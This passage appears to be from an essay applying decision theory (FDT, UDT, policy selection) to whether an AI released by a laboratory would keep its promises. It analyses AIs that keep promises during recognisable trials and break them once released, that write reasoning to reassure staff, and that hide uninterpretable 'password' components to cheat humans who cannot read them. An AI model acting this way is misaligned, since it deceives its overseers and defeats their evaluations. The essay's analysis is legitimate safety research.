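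So a good record can give the AI a reason to keep its word if it might have mistaken some of the earlier deals for real ones. But this calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the AI has learned to recognise one design of trial, repeating that design adds nothing. The AI could also make mistakes rarer by waiting until it is almost certain that a deal is final before breaking it.

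### Whether the earlier answers stay fixed

The table assumes that the AI can imagine changing its answer in the final deal while its earlier answers stay the same. Schwarz asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* whether FDT allows this. If FDT recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′, can an agent imagine a different recommendation in P while the one in P′ stays the same? If not, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different problem.

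This could make the AI keep the final deal. If it imagined breaking that deal, it would also have to imagine that it had cheated in the earlier ones, and then the laboratory would never have released it. The AI would then have as much reason to keep the deal with a laboratory that had seen only small deals as with one that could read its reasoning directly.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a defence of FDT, uses the rule that copies of an agent must give the same output if they receive the same input, but can decide independently if their inputs differ. The essay applies this to Newcomb's Revenge, in which Omicron gives an agent $1,000,000 if a simulation of the agent takes both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The simulated copy sees Omega and the real one sees Omicron, so if each understands the whole arrangement, they can decide separately, and each does best by taking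 both boxes.

One reader objects that this seems equivalent to telling the simulation that it is a simulation, which would make it a poor guide to the agent's real behaviour. The laboratory's trials have the same problem if the AI can recognise them.

The essay's rule is too simple, because two inputs can differ in a way that doesn't affect the reasoning. A reply on LessWrong describes a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent, one in a red room and one in a blue room. If we swap "red" and "blue" throughout the reasoning that leads one copy to cooperate, we get equally valid reasoning that leads the other to cooperate. The copies therefore make the same choice even though they can tell their rooms apart.

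The AI would not be released if it cheated in an earlier deal, but it would lose nothing by cheating in the final one. An AI that considers the consequences will therefore reason differently in the two situations.

An AI that asked only whether it had promised would treat small and large promises the same way, because the stakes would play no part in its decision. A laboratory could then learn how it would treat a large promise by watching it keep small ones. But an AI that also asks whether the laboratory's decision depended on its own is considering more than whether it promised, so its record with small promises is a less reliable guide to how it would treat a large one.

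### Kinds of agents and what they value

Schwarz also questions why FDT makes agents imagine that a mathematical function has a different output. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem", which is an ordinary possibility.

This would make a good record count for more. Suppose everyone who would keep the final deal has a clean record, but only 80 per cent of those who would break it have one, because the other 20 per cent were careless. If an AI supposes that it would break the deal, it gives itself a 20 per cent chance of never having been released. It then has a reason to keep any promise that takes away less than 20 per cent of what it gains from being released.

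But this treats the AI as a random member of a group. An AI that kept its record clean because it planned to cheat later would not have been careless. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a related point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, arguing that if an agent asks what it would expect on learning its algorithm's output, FDT becomes an updateless version of EDT. The agent would then take one box even if the predictor only checked for a gene that people who take both boxes tend to have, which is the sort of correlation FDT is supposed to ignore.

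Schwarz would rather change what the agent wants than its decision theory. A causal decision theorist who cared about other people, or was too proud to give in to blackmail, would do many of the things that FDT recommends. An AI that disliked breaking promises would also have a reason to keep the final deal, even if the laboratory's decision had not depended on the AI's.

A record of kept promises could be good evidence of such a dislike. If the AI keeps small promises because it values keeping its word, it may well keep a large one for the same reason. But an AI that keeps small promises only so that it will be released would have the same record. To tell the two apart, the laboratory would need to see the AI keep promises when it believes cheating would go unpunished.

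### What the AI says about itself

The laboratory could instead ask the AI what it would do in the final deal and read its reasoning. This gives the laboratory another output of the policy, f(question about the final deal). If the AI can distinguish the question from the deal itself, it can say that it would pay and later refuse, just as it can keep the early deals and break the final one. The laboratory's choice would depend on the AI's decision only if the AI, like the one in the last section, foresaw what it would do and could not lie about it.

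Readers of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* disagree about whether the driver's guess in Parfit's hitchhiker depends on the traveller's decision. The essay says that a random driver cannot read source code but can learn something, because people constantly reveal what rules they follow. One reader objects that this is not enough for FDT to recommend paying a human driver, because she sees only things like facial expressions, which correlate with the traveller's decision, and isn't running the traveller's algorithm.

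If the driver reads only the traveller's belief about paying from their face, an FDT agent might prefer to spend $50 to believe, temporarily and falsely, that it would pay $100. But one participant in the discussion concedes that FDT might recommend paying if the belief is a consequence of the agent's own output.

That concession seems right for a traveller who knows their own intentions and cannot hide them. Deciding to keep the money would change what they believed, and therefore how they looked and what the driver did. But the example of the false belief shows how easily the driver's action can stop depending on the traveller's decision. An agent that can make its visible beliefs differ from its plans has a reason to do so whenever it would lose less that way than by paying.

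An AI's stated reasoning is therefore most useful if the AI uses it to decide and could not easily have written something else. If the AI writes it afterwards to reassure the laboratory, it shows only what the AI wants people to read.

### Other AIs and their makers

A laboratory might have no record of how a new AI behaves but a long record of how similar AIs have behaved. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether changing the algorithm of Claude Opus 4.6 would also change that of Claude Opus 4.7, a later version of Anthropic's model. Bentham's Bulldog sees no way to answer, because FDT has no general method for tracing such connections.

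Demski gives a partial answer using MacAskill's example of the Scots. Suppose that 10 per cent of Scots read a particular fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with why a Scottish agent takes both boxes. If the agent imagines taking one box, it might also imagine those 10 per cent doing the same. Demski says this may be too few people to change the prediction.

Whether the AI's choice affects the laboratory's decision depends on how close that decision is. Suppose 90 of 100 earlier AIs kept their deals. The new AI thinks that if it were going to break its deal, ten of those 90 would have broken theirs for the same reasons, leaving 80 successes. A laboratory that requires at least 80 would still release it, but one that requires 85 would not, so only the stricter laboratory gives the AI a reason to keep its deal.

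The connection would be strongest between AIs that use the same procedure in the same situation. Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children, although he knows they would make him miserable. He believes his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having them. Schwarz finds this recommendation strange and says it leaves people who follow FDT with much worse lives than causal theorists have.

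A series of identical AI models could be in the same position if the laboratory releases each model only when the previous one kept its deal. If a model imagines that its procedure returns "break", it must also imagine that the previous model broke its deal and that the laboratory never released the current one. It therefore keeps its deal, even though the laboratory has never examined it. The models' different serial numbers are as irrelevant as the colours of the rooms.

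The first model is the problem, because the laboratory had no earlier model to go by when it released it. If the first model knows this and does not care about later models, it has no such reason to pay, and the laboratory never releases the second. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues similarly that the man's earliest ancestor to face the choice would have had no reason to accept a miserable life.

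A laboratory might also follow a rule such as "trust this developer". If the laboratory checks only the developer's name, the AI has no reason to keep the deal, as before. But if the laboratory trusts the developer because the developer has examined the AI, the laboratory's choice can depend on the AI's decision through that examination. Any laboratory that relied on the developer would benefit if the developer could work out what the AI would do with its freedom. If the developer only watched the AI keep small promises, trusting the developer is no better than watching the AI keep them.

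### From a coincidence to a prediction

MacAskill thinks FDT draws an implausibly sharp line between correlation and prediction. He imagines a physical process that both inclines people to take one box and determines whether there is money in it. Under FDT this correlation doesn't matter, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. But if another agent looks at the process, predicts who will take one box and puts in the money, FDT presumably recommends taking one box. MacAskill then imagines simpler and simpler agents in that role, including one that does not understand what it is doing, and argues that at some point a tiny change must reverse FDT's recommendation.

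Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such reversals. An option worth 1 is better than one worth 0.999, but a small change in their values can reverse the ranking. In the laboratory's case, as the keeper gets better at reading the AI, a_B falls gradually and so does the value of breaking the deal. At some point keeping the deal becomes better, but neither value has to jump. This reply answers MacAskill only if dependence can be a matter of degree. If the keeper either counts as running the AI's algorithm or does not, a tiny change could reduce a_B from 1 to almost 0.

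MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He describes a calculator from a foreign country that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators run the same algorithm if people in that country use the minus sign for positive numbers, but not if they use it for negative numbers. If the algorithm depends on how people interpret the symbols, there may also be no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm.

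Demski calls this a big challenge for FDT, but argues that other questions, such as whether an organism is suffering, also depend on facts of this kind. Demski also suggests that an agent's view of what would follow if its output were different could be subjective, like its prior probabilities. A LessWrong commenter proposes a practical test, which is whether knowing one calculator's output helps to work out the other's. It does here, so the difference in notation doesn't matter. A guess from past behaviour is harder to judge because it isn't clear what, if anything, in the keeper's thinking corresponds to the AI's decision.

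Bentham's Bulldog argues that the method of prediction should not matter if two methods always give the same result. In the example, one predictor checks for a gene that correlates 99.9 per cent with taking both boxes. Another simulates the agent and makes the same mistakes as the first. According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT implausibly recommends taking both boxes in the first case but only one in the second.

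People replying on LessWrong dispute this and say that an agent following FDT takes both boxes in each case. If the simulation always agrees with the gene, FDT's recommendation has no effect on what the simulated agent does. The same reasoning applies to two laboratories that always agree, one of which reads records while the other claims to read minds. The AI needs to ask whether they would still have agreed if it had the same record but had planned to break the deal. If so, the second laboratory was not reading its plans.

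### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026 a decision theorist proposed a variant called pragmatic FDT, which avoids defining when two algorithms are the same. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then searches for mappings between its decisions and other parts of the world, such as a predictor's forecast. For each mapping, it works out which act would be best if the mapping were real, allowing for the chance that it is not. If no mapping leads to an act with a better expected result than the one CDT recommends, the agent follows CDT.

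A mapping can be partial. Two negotiators from the same culture may respond in the same way to a low offer but have little else in common. To test a mapping, the agent looks for cases in which the two sides do not match. It can also run randomised trials to check whether a predictor relies on something superficial, such as a gene. In the laboratory's case, the AI could look for evidence that the laboratory had ever turned away an AI with a clean record because of what that AI was planning.

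Let p be the AI's probability that the laboratory's choice really mirrors the AI's own decision, and suppose the laboratory would otherwise release the AI whatever the AI decided. As in the model of translucent players, the AI should keep the deal if p is greater than c/V. Dependence is then a matter of degree, as Demski's reply to MacAskill requires.

The proposal describes predictors of increasing ability. If the predictor goes only by nationality, the agent takes both boxes because its decision cannot change its nationality. Scots who take one box overestimate this predictor. Once they realise their mistake, they can take both boxes and find the large one full, because the predictor still expects Scots to take one.

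A perceptive person who relies on gut instinct is a better predictor, and the agent's decision has some real connection with their guess. The agent would like to convey that it will take one box if the person is perceptive enough to see this, and both boxes otherwise. That is hard to communicate, though people who know each other well may manage it. So the agent usually takes both boxes, and the person usually predicts this correctly.

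When the predictor runs a full simulation, the mapping is easy to find and the agent takes one box. But if the agent is clever enough to detect the simulation, it takes one box in the simulation and both in reality, just as the AI in the table keeps the early deals and breaks the last one. As the two sides become more capable, the recommendation therefore changes twice. Under the proposal, this is acceptable because the agent should change its decision when a usable mapping appears or disappears.

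Laboratory staff who have worked with an AI for a long time are perhaps most like the perceptive person. The verdict on that case uses no numbers and seems too hasty for Newcomb's usual prizes. By the proposal's own method, an agent should give up $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000 if the probability that the person's guess mirrors its decision is above one in a thousand. Someone with real insight could probably exceed that threshold. The verdict is more plausible if the AI has promised half of V, because p would then have to be greater than one half for the method to favour keeping the promise.

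The agent also needs to be able to carry out the plan that a mapping suggests. A hitchhiker might do best by only pretending to be trustworthy, but be unable to pretend convincingly. The proposal suggests that such a person could become genuinely willing to pay by focusing on gratitude towards the driver. An AI that cannot fake good faith is in the same position. As long as it cannot, it may have a reason to keep its word even to a partner who judges it only by its behaviour.

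## Whether the reason survives when the AI outgrows its partner

By the time a released AI has to keep its promise, it may be far more capable than it was when it promised. Like the AI in Soares's story that looks back on its keeper, it may be able to reconstruct everything the laboratory's staff thought before they released it. This could weaken its reason to keep the promise in two ways. The AI might calculate what the staff were bound to decide and then treat their decision as settled, even if they had judged the AI correctly. Or it might discover that they had never really judged it.

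### A predictor that the agent can simulate

Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor". Gary Drescher posed it, and Vladimir Slepnev published a version in 2011. It is Newcomb's problem with an agent that has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor cannot run the agent's program to the end, but she knows enough about it to reason about what it will do. The agent can simulate all of the predictor's reasoning before it chooses, so it knows whether she filled the opaque box.

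Whatever forecast the agent calculates, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both. The predictor can work this out without running the agent's program, so she leaves the $1 million out of its box and the agent gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that could not calculate her forecast would have taken one box and got the $1 million.

This resembles the transparent boxes problem, in which an updateless agent leaves the $1,000 behind even though it can see the million, except that here the agent learns about the box by calculating rather than by looking. The standard versions of UDT do not update on observations, but they do use what they calculate. Slepnev thought the problem was that these versions have no way to stop thinking. The agent cannot prove that if it takes one box, the forecast will have been that it takes one box, because it does not know that it will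 use only a small part of its computing power to look for the proof.

A released AI could fail in the same way. It might follow UDT by keeping in mind that the laboratory could have refused, but then prove from what it knows about the staff that they were always going to say yes.

### Calculating a forecast and trusting it

Superior computing power is only part of the problem. One post collected in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, by a contributor called orthonormal, works through two cases with opposite results. In both, the agent and the predictor search for mathematical proofs, as FairBot does. One of them uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and can search through proofs of any length. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, but it has to stop searching at some large limit.

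The predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from highest to lowest, starting with $1,001,000. For each payoff, it looks for a proof that one of its acts would produce that amount, and it performs the first act for which it finds a proof.

When the agent has the stronger axioms, it takes one box and gets the million. Its search has to end, so a proof in Peano arithmetic can trace the search step by step and establish what the agent does. The agent can prove this, and also that Peano arithmetic proves only truths. It can therefore prove that it will take one box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. So it can prove that taking one box produces $1,000,000, and it finds no proof of anything better.

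When the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent can follow the predictor's search to its end. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes produces $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both produces $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both. The predictor can find this argument well within its limit, so it leaves the box empty.

The agent that gets the million can prove that the forecast will be right without first calculating what it is. The agent that gets $1,000 can calculate the forecast, but its axioms are too weak to prove that the predictor's axioms are sound. Arguably, this agent is right to take both boxes, since it cannot prove that the predictor is right. It is still worrying that it can prove that taking one box would get it nothing, but cannot prove that taking one box would get it a million.

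An AI might have very good reason to think that a laboratory judges AIs correctly, and it could keep its side of a deal for that reason. But if it first calculates what the laboratory concluded and treats that conclusion as fixed, the laboratory's reliability no longer gives it a reason to keep the deal.

### Whether a weak predictor is a rock

In an early forum discussion, one participant argued that the puzzle shows nothing wrong with UDT, because the weak predictor's forecast does not depend on the agent's decision. She is in effect a rock with "both boxes" written on it, so the agent should not be blamed for taking both boxes.

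Dai answered some thirteen years later that the predictor is reasoning about the agent. She knows that it follows a version of UDT that still updates on logical facts, and that it is powerful enough to simulate her. She infers that it will do so, treat her forecast as fixed, and prefer to take both boxes whatever she forecasts. She therefore forecasts that it will take both. Her conclusion correctly reflects how the agent works, and would have been different for an agent that worked differently. Another participant in the early discussion granted that her forecast does not depend on the agent's decision in UDT's sense of "depend", but thought it was an open question whether that sense is the right one.

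Yudkowsky and Soares are predictors of this kind. They cannot simulate a superintelligence, but they conclude from general features of such a mind that it would break its promises, and they advise people not to make the deal. If a laboratory took this advice, but would have released an AI whose decision procedure gave good grounds to expect it to keep its promises, the laboratory's decision would depend on how AIs decide. This can be true even if the laboratory is less clever than the AI, just as a chess player can be sure that a program will beat her without foreseeing any of its moves.

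This sort of general reasoning distinguishes between kinds of AI, so it helps only if the laboratory can tell which kind it has.

### Ignoring what one has worked out

A natural remedy is to extend updatelessness to logical facts. A comment under Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) explains the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agent that proves its opponent will not swerve should perhaps not treat this as fixed when it chooses.

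Nobody knows how to do this in general. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) gives a small example of what goes wrong. An agent takes either $5 or $10. It has worked out the value of a certain bit, 0 or 1. A much more powerful predictor has not, and considers both values equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, but only if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0.

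Suppose the reward is $100. An agent that takes $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1 averages $57.50. Garrabrant's agent learns to take the $10 almost every time, so it gets about $10. When it knows the bit is 0, it sees no reward to win, and when it knows the bit is 1, it can't control what it would have done if the bit had been 0. People have the same problem with secrets. Someone who wants to keep a secret later has to decline to answer some questions now, while there is nothing to hide.

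An agent that had not yet computed the bit, but foresaw that it would take the $10 in either case, might want to commit to taking the $5. It would then prefer a different decision theory, which Garrabrant regards as a bad sign for the one it has.

If the bit came from a coin the agent had watched, UDT would solve the problem. An agent that has seen heads can still describe a consistent world in which the coin landed tails, and it can go back to the probabilities it had before the toss. But an agent that has proved that the staff's reasoning ends in "release" cannot describe a consistent world in which the same reasoning ends in "refuse". It would have to go back to what it believed before it found the proof. Garrabrant's agent forms such beliefs with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it calculates. This agent has no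 proper prior to return to, and Demski points out that there are almost no theoretical guarantees about the quality of its early beliefs. He also notes that thinking longer is a kind of updating, which is awkward for a theory in which agents are not supposed to update.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that an agent that honoured every commitment it would have made at the beginning would be acting on the beliefs of something that knew nothing about the universe. If those included beliefs about mathematics, an early mistake might leave it following a bad strategy forever. The essay argues for an agent that uses everything it knows now to decide how to bind itself from now on. Such an AI could still make deals with a laboratory, provided that it foresaw them and bound itself before the laboratory decided.

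A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes another proposal, that agents update on what they calculate but not on what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replies that calculation and observation can't be sharply separated, and that other agents might not give up the advantages of ignoring what they calculate. The commenter accepts that the proposal loses some value. Part of that loss would fall on people who deal with AIs, because a mature AI could probably calculate what any given person would decide and would then treat the decision as settled.

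### Choosing a policy after a little thought

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) offers a compromise. The agent thinks briefly and uses its rough beliefs at that point to choose a policy for using whatever it works out later. It then thinks for much longer and follows the policy.

Choosing a policy early handles the version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is stronger than the predictor. At the early stage, the agent cannot yet calculate the predictor's forecast, but it can see that policies of taking one box tend to go with a full box, so it chooses such a policy. The predictor is weaker than the finished agent but strong enough to repeat this short calculation, so she fills the box. By the time the agent can calculate that the box is full, it has already chosen its policy. If she fills the box whenever she is at least 95 per cent confident that the agent will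 take only one box, the agent can choose a policy of taking only one box slightly more than 95 per cent of the time.

Demski also considers an agent that was created to plant flowers but has an unrelated goal. Its creator examined the code very carefully and ran it only because the agent would predictably plant them. Planting is somewhat bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. This resembles the laboratory's bargain, except that the agent gains existence rather than release.

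The agent plants the flowers if it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists. But a designer might well give it sense data or facts about itself from the start, from which it could infer that it exists. It would then choose its policy after the creator had already decided, and policy selection would no longer easily solve the problem. An AI in a box is better placed, because it can choose its policy while the laboratory is still deciding.

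Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick". It works only if the agent chooses its policy after it has formed sensible beliefs but before it learns what it needs to ignore, and the theory has no principled way to find that moment. One commenter thinks no general method can exist, because picking the right moment requires already knowing which facts to ignore.

### Careful and careless partners

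Suppose an AI gets past these difficulties and never treats a partner's decision as settled merely because the AI can calculate it. It will then keep its promise to a weaker partner who judged the AI correctly, as long as the promise is not too large. But it may still cheat a partner who did not judge it at all.

In an earlier example, only ten of 100 possible keepers could read the AI, and it had promised very little. Suppose instead that half of the partners an AI might meet are careful and accept only an AI that would keep its deal with them, while the other half are careless and accept every AI.

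If the AI can never find out which kind of partner it met, it has to treat them alike. It gets V − c if it always keeps its promise. If it always breaks its promise, it gets V from careless partners and nothing from careful ones, for an average of V/2. So keeping the promise is better when c/V is below one half.

If the AI can find out whether a partner is careful before it has to pay, it can keep its promise to careful partners and break it with careless ones. It then gets V − c half of the time and V the other half, an average of V − c/2.

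| Policy | Average gain | If it promised 25% of V | If it promised 75% of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | V − c | 75% of V | 25% of V |
| Always break | V/2 | 50% of V | 50% of V |
| Keep with the careful, break with the careless | V − c/2 | 87.5% of V | 62.5% of V |

Keeping promises only to careful partners does better on average than always keeping them if the AI loses anything by keeping a promise, and better than always breaking them if it loses less than the whole gain from the deal. The AI expects these averages before it has met anyone, so updatelessness alone does not protect careless partners, since an agent that judges policies from its prior will also choose the selective policy.

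An AI that looks back learns what its partner decided and also how its partner decided. The AI's policy had no influence on whether the partner was careful, so the AI loses nothing by acting on that information. (It would lose something if careful partners also refused AIs that cheat careless ones.)

Careless partners also cannot count on the AI to avoid learning that they are careless. In a comment on Soto's post, Yudkowsky says that an updateless agent does not have to stay ignorant of anything, and describes learning as "reacting to new information the way your past self would want". A past self that cared only about its gains and expected to meet some careless partners would want the AI to cheat them. Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but says the difficulty is deciding which information their actions should depend on, since others can sometimes exploit that dependence. A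 careless partner who has already released the AI cannot exploit such a dependence.

When the AI promises a large share of its gain, its ability to tell careful partners from careless ones helps the careful ones. An AI that had promised 75 per cent and could not tell them apart would do best to break its word with everyone, so careful partners would turn it away. If it can tell them apart, it has a reason to pay the careful ones, and they can safely accept the deal. When the promise is below half, careful partners can make the deal in either case, and the only effect of the AI's ability is that careless partners go unpaid.

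If the AI is not certain that its partner was careless, breaking its promise gains it c if the partner was careless and loses it V − c if the partner was careful. Breaking is therefore better only if the probability that the partner was careless is above 1 − c/V. This threshold falls as the promise grows, from 99 per cent for a promise of 1 per cent of V to 75 per cent for a quarter of V and 50 per cent for half.

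### A game that the weaker player wins

A stronger party's ability to predict sometimes works in the weaker party's favour. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a game of Slepnev's in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars; otherwise, neither receives anything. The AI follows UDT and can simulate the person completely. The person knows only that the AI is a very good predictor, and writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1.

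When the AI simulates the person, the person has in effect moved first, as if they had announced their strategy. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. According to *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), these are the formal games most closely related to games in which one player can simulate another.

People cannot get an AI to keep its promises in the same way, by being too stubborn to argue with. Writing 9 works because the AI gets nothing if it asks for more than 1, so its best reply is to write 1. But a partner who has already released the AI has nothing left to withhold, so the AI's best reply is to keep everything.

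The laboratory could demand 90 per cent of the universe earlier, while the AI is still in its box, and refuse to negotiate. The AI might well agree, but the laboratory would still have only a promise, though of a larger share.

An AI that did not treat the person's number as settled would be harder to exploit. It might write 5 whatever the person wrote, and a person who understood this would also write 5. It might even insist on 9, since, as Demski notes, an updateless agent can bully opponents who only respond to what it does. So treating the person's choice as settled lets people win Slepnev's game, but it also leads an AI to cheat a weaker partner who judged it correctly. Logical updatelessness would make the AI more trustworthy for careful people and also a tougher negotiator.

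### Whether the young AI can bind the mature one

All of this assumes that the AI that must keep the promise is the same one that made it, only smarter. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend thinking of the weaker AI as "a different person" from its smarter version. The weaker AI may sincerely want to make a promise that binds the smarter one but be unable to. They compare this to promises people made at age four, which most adults do not feel obliged to keep. They warn against taking the comparison too far, and conclude from it only that a mature mind will judge the promise with much more context and clarity than the immature mind had when it made it.

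The comparison leaves out what matters most to a functional decision theorist, which is that the mature AI is free only because the laboratory accepted the young AI's offer. A child grows up whether or not anyone believes the promise, and adults rarely stake anything important on it. A closer comparison would be a woman who is alive only because a surgeon operated on her when she was four, having correctly foreseen that she would one day pay. Under FDT, she should pay, even if she remembered nothing of the promise and had changed in every other way.

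Under FDT, the mature AI has reason to keep the deal if the laboratory's decision depended on the function that the AI now computes. If the AI has only gained knowledge as it matured, it may still be computing the same function with more information as input. If its goals or its way of deciding have changed, it is computing a new function. A laboratory that examined only the young AI would have released it whatever the new function returned, so the mature AI has no reason of its own to keep the deal. It would have a reason, despite all the changes, if the laboratory could trace how the young AI would develop and what it would decide at the end. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would need to do this, and that it looks far harder than finding out whether the young AI believes it will keep the deal.

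The young AI might instead build the promise into its successor. The laboratory would then have to judge whether the young AI means to do this and whether the promise will last as the AI becomes more capable. If the laboratory is 90 per cent confident that the young AI means to do it, and thinks such a promise lasts half the time, it should put the chance that the successor keeps the promise at 45 per cent.

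Whether the young AI has a reason to bind its successor can depend on when the laboratory examined it. Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent following causal decision theory will rewrite itself to do well in predictions that others will later make from its code, but not if they already have a copy. In their example, a blackmailer has a copy of a trading agent's original code and will demand $100 million only if studying the copy shows that the agent would pay. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse, but it declines because doing so cannot cause any change in the copy. If it is certain that the copy would also decline to rewrite itself, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from rewriting it.

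A laboratory that studies last week's copy of an AI is in the same position as the blackmailer. An AI that follows causal decision theory sees no point in binding itself today, because doing so can't change the copy. An FDT agent reasons that the copy computes the same function and would bind itself too, so the staff will find that it keeps its word.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that earlier intentions carry much weight. People who stick to a plan for its supposed benefits may overestimate what their intentions can do, because they could have decided otherwise and so never really committed themselves. DiGiovanni also rejects the idea of a self that chose its policies before knowing whether it would exist, writing, "There's no 0-me who floated around in a void". A mature AI that shared this view would keep the young AI's promise only if the young AI had left it unable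 or unwilling to break it.

According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Garrabrant sees a close analogy between these problems and aligning an agent's present self with its past self. A young AI that wants paperclips has to solve some version of this alignment problem for its own sake, because it gains little if it grows into an AI that wants staples. If it can preserve its goals as it grows, it may be able to preserve a promise as well. But preserving its goals won't be enough, because a mature AI that still wants only paperclips will see keeping the promise as a waste of paperclips.

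## Whether other partners give the AI a reason to keep faith with everyone

A mature AI that wants only paperclips would still keep its promise to the laboratory if breaking it would lose more paperclips elsewhere than it gained. The AI may hope to trade with alien civilisations or other AIs that can read it far better than people can. The last section assumed that such careful partners care only about how the AI treats them. If they also turn away any AI that cheats careless partners, the AI has a reason to keep its deals with people who could not have predicted it. Kaarel's argument about announcements depended on peers who would catch the AI in a lie, but these partners only have to inspect it.

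### Cooperating with a rock

Like PrudentBot, an agent that follows a logical decision theory normally defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Soares concedes an exception in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Suppose the agent expects 10 per cent of the parties it meets to be such rocks, and the other 90 per cent to cooperate only with an agent that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. The agent then does best by cooperating with rocks too.

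The payoffs that If Anyone Builds It uses for the prisoner's dilemma show why. Two prisoners each serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Counting years in prison as losses, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets −2 from every meeting. An agent that exploits rocks gets −1 from each rock, but the judges defect against it, so it defects too and gets −3. If r is the share of rocks, its average is

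r(−1) + (1 − r)(−3) = −3 + 2r.

Cooperating with everyone is better when r is below one half. In Soares's example, cooperating with everyone gives −2, while exploiting the rocks gives −2.8.

Knowing which parties are rocks, meaning they act the same way whatever the agent's policy is, does not help the agent win the cooperation of judges. PrudentBot can exploit rocks and keep FairBot's cooperation because FairBot checks only whether PrudentBot will cooperate with it. A judge looks at the whole policy, so an agent that exploits only rocks still loses every judge's cooperation.

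### Counting partners by their wealth

The formula weights all meetings equally. If the stakes differ between meetings, r has to be the rocks' share of the total stakes. Suppose an agent meets nine judges and one rock, but has twenty times as much at stake with the rock as with any one judge. The rock then accounts for 20/29 of the total, or 69 per cent, and the agent does better by exploiting it even though nine in ten of its partners are judges.

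Soares thinks a released AI would be in this position. He measures its partners' wealth by how many paperclips they could bring it. He regards people who release an AI blindly as rocks who have handed over everything it can reach from Earth. If the AI promised them half, the judges would have to offer trade worth more than that half to give it a reason to keep the promise. Soares thinks all the aliens together probably do not offer that much. He also doubts that many of them would object to a broken promise, since he sees nothing especially virtuous in cooperating with a rock. He thinks anyone who wants to avoid exploitation should stop cooperating blindly instead of hoping that there are many alien judges.

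A commenter questions the estimate of what aliens could offer, because it depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to make as many copies as possible of one tiny shape, the AI competes with everyone else for matter, and there is little to gain from trade. But the goal might be for some shape never to exist. Aliens who had no use for that shape could help meet this goal across many galaxies while giving up almost nothing. The commenter doubts that anyone can say with confidence which kind of goal an AI would have.

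Soares's argument about wealth is also much weaker for small promises. Suppose an AI expects its trade with judges, if they exist, to be worth a hundred-thousandth of the reachable universe. It would break a promise to give away half the universe. But if it had promised a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the total, it would have a reason to keep the promise even if it thought the chance that judges exist was only one in 10¹⁸. With chances this small, though, the AI would also have to consider equally unlikely parties with the opposite preference, who might refuse to deal with anyone that wastes resources on keeping promises to those who can't predict it.

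People who release an AI get little protection from the fact that exploiters might run out of unconditional cooperators to exploit. If Anyone Builds It describes tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which successful strategies multiply. Unconditional cooperators usually vanish almost immediately, and strategies that live by exploiting them then do badly. But a civilisation can release an AI that exploits it only once, so it can't learn from the mistake, and new civilisations that have never heard of the others may keep arising.

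### The password

An AI that wants to trade with partners who can read its mind, and also cheat people who can't, needs some way to tell them apart. Soares imagines that it adds a few parts to its own mind, in places people cannot interpret, that make it cooperate only with those who give a password ("potato" in the example). Its human keeper overlooks these parts and lets the AI out, never learning that there was a password. An alien superintelligence can read the AI well enough to find the password, so it gives it and gets an honest partner.

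Yudkowsky and Soares's car dealer, who is honest with mechanics, uses the same method. The password lets the AI test a partner's skill without first working out what the partner was thinking.

Discerning partners who see the password might refuse to deal with the AI. Some might refuse on principle, as judges do, and others might be only just capable of understanding the AI's mind and lose track of it when it adds more parts. Soares thinks trade with the principled ones, like trade with the judges, is probably worth less than half the universe. He is less sure about the others and does not know how much obscurity an AI would settle on, since more obscurity lets it exploit more partners who cannot predict it but drives away those who find it hard to follow. If many evolved species release AIs they cannot predict, he expects the gains from exploiting those species to be very large, and he would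 be surprised if alien superintelligences balked at a few extra parts.

The more the AI has promised people, the more trade with other partners it can lose and still gain from the password. Suppose its trade with aliens is worth 40 per cent of the reachable universe. If it promised people half the universe, the password is worth having even if every alien refuses to deal with it. But if it promised them only 1 per cent, the password is not worth having if it drives away more than one fortieth of the alien trade.

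### Defectors whom nobody can identify

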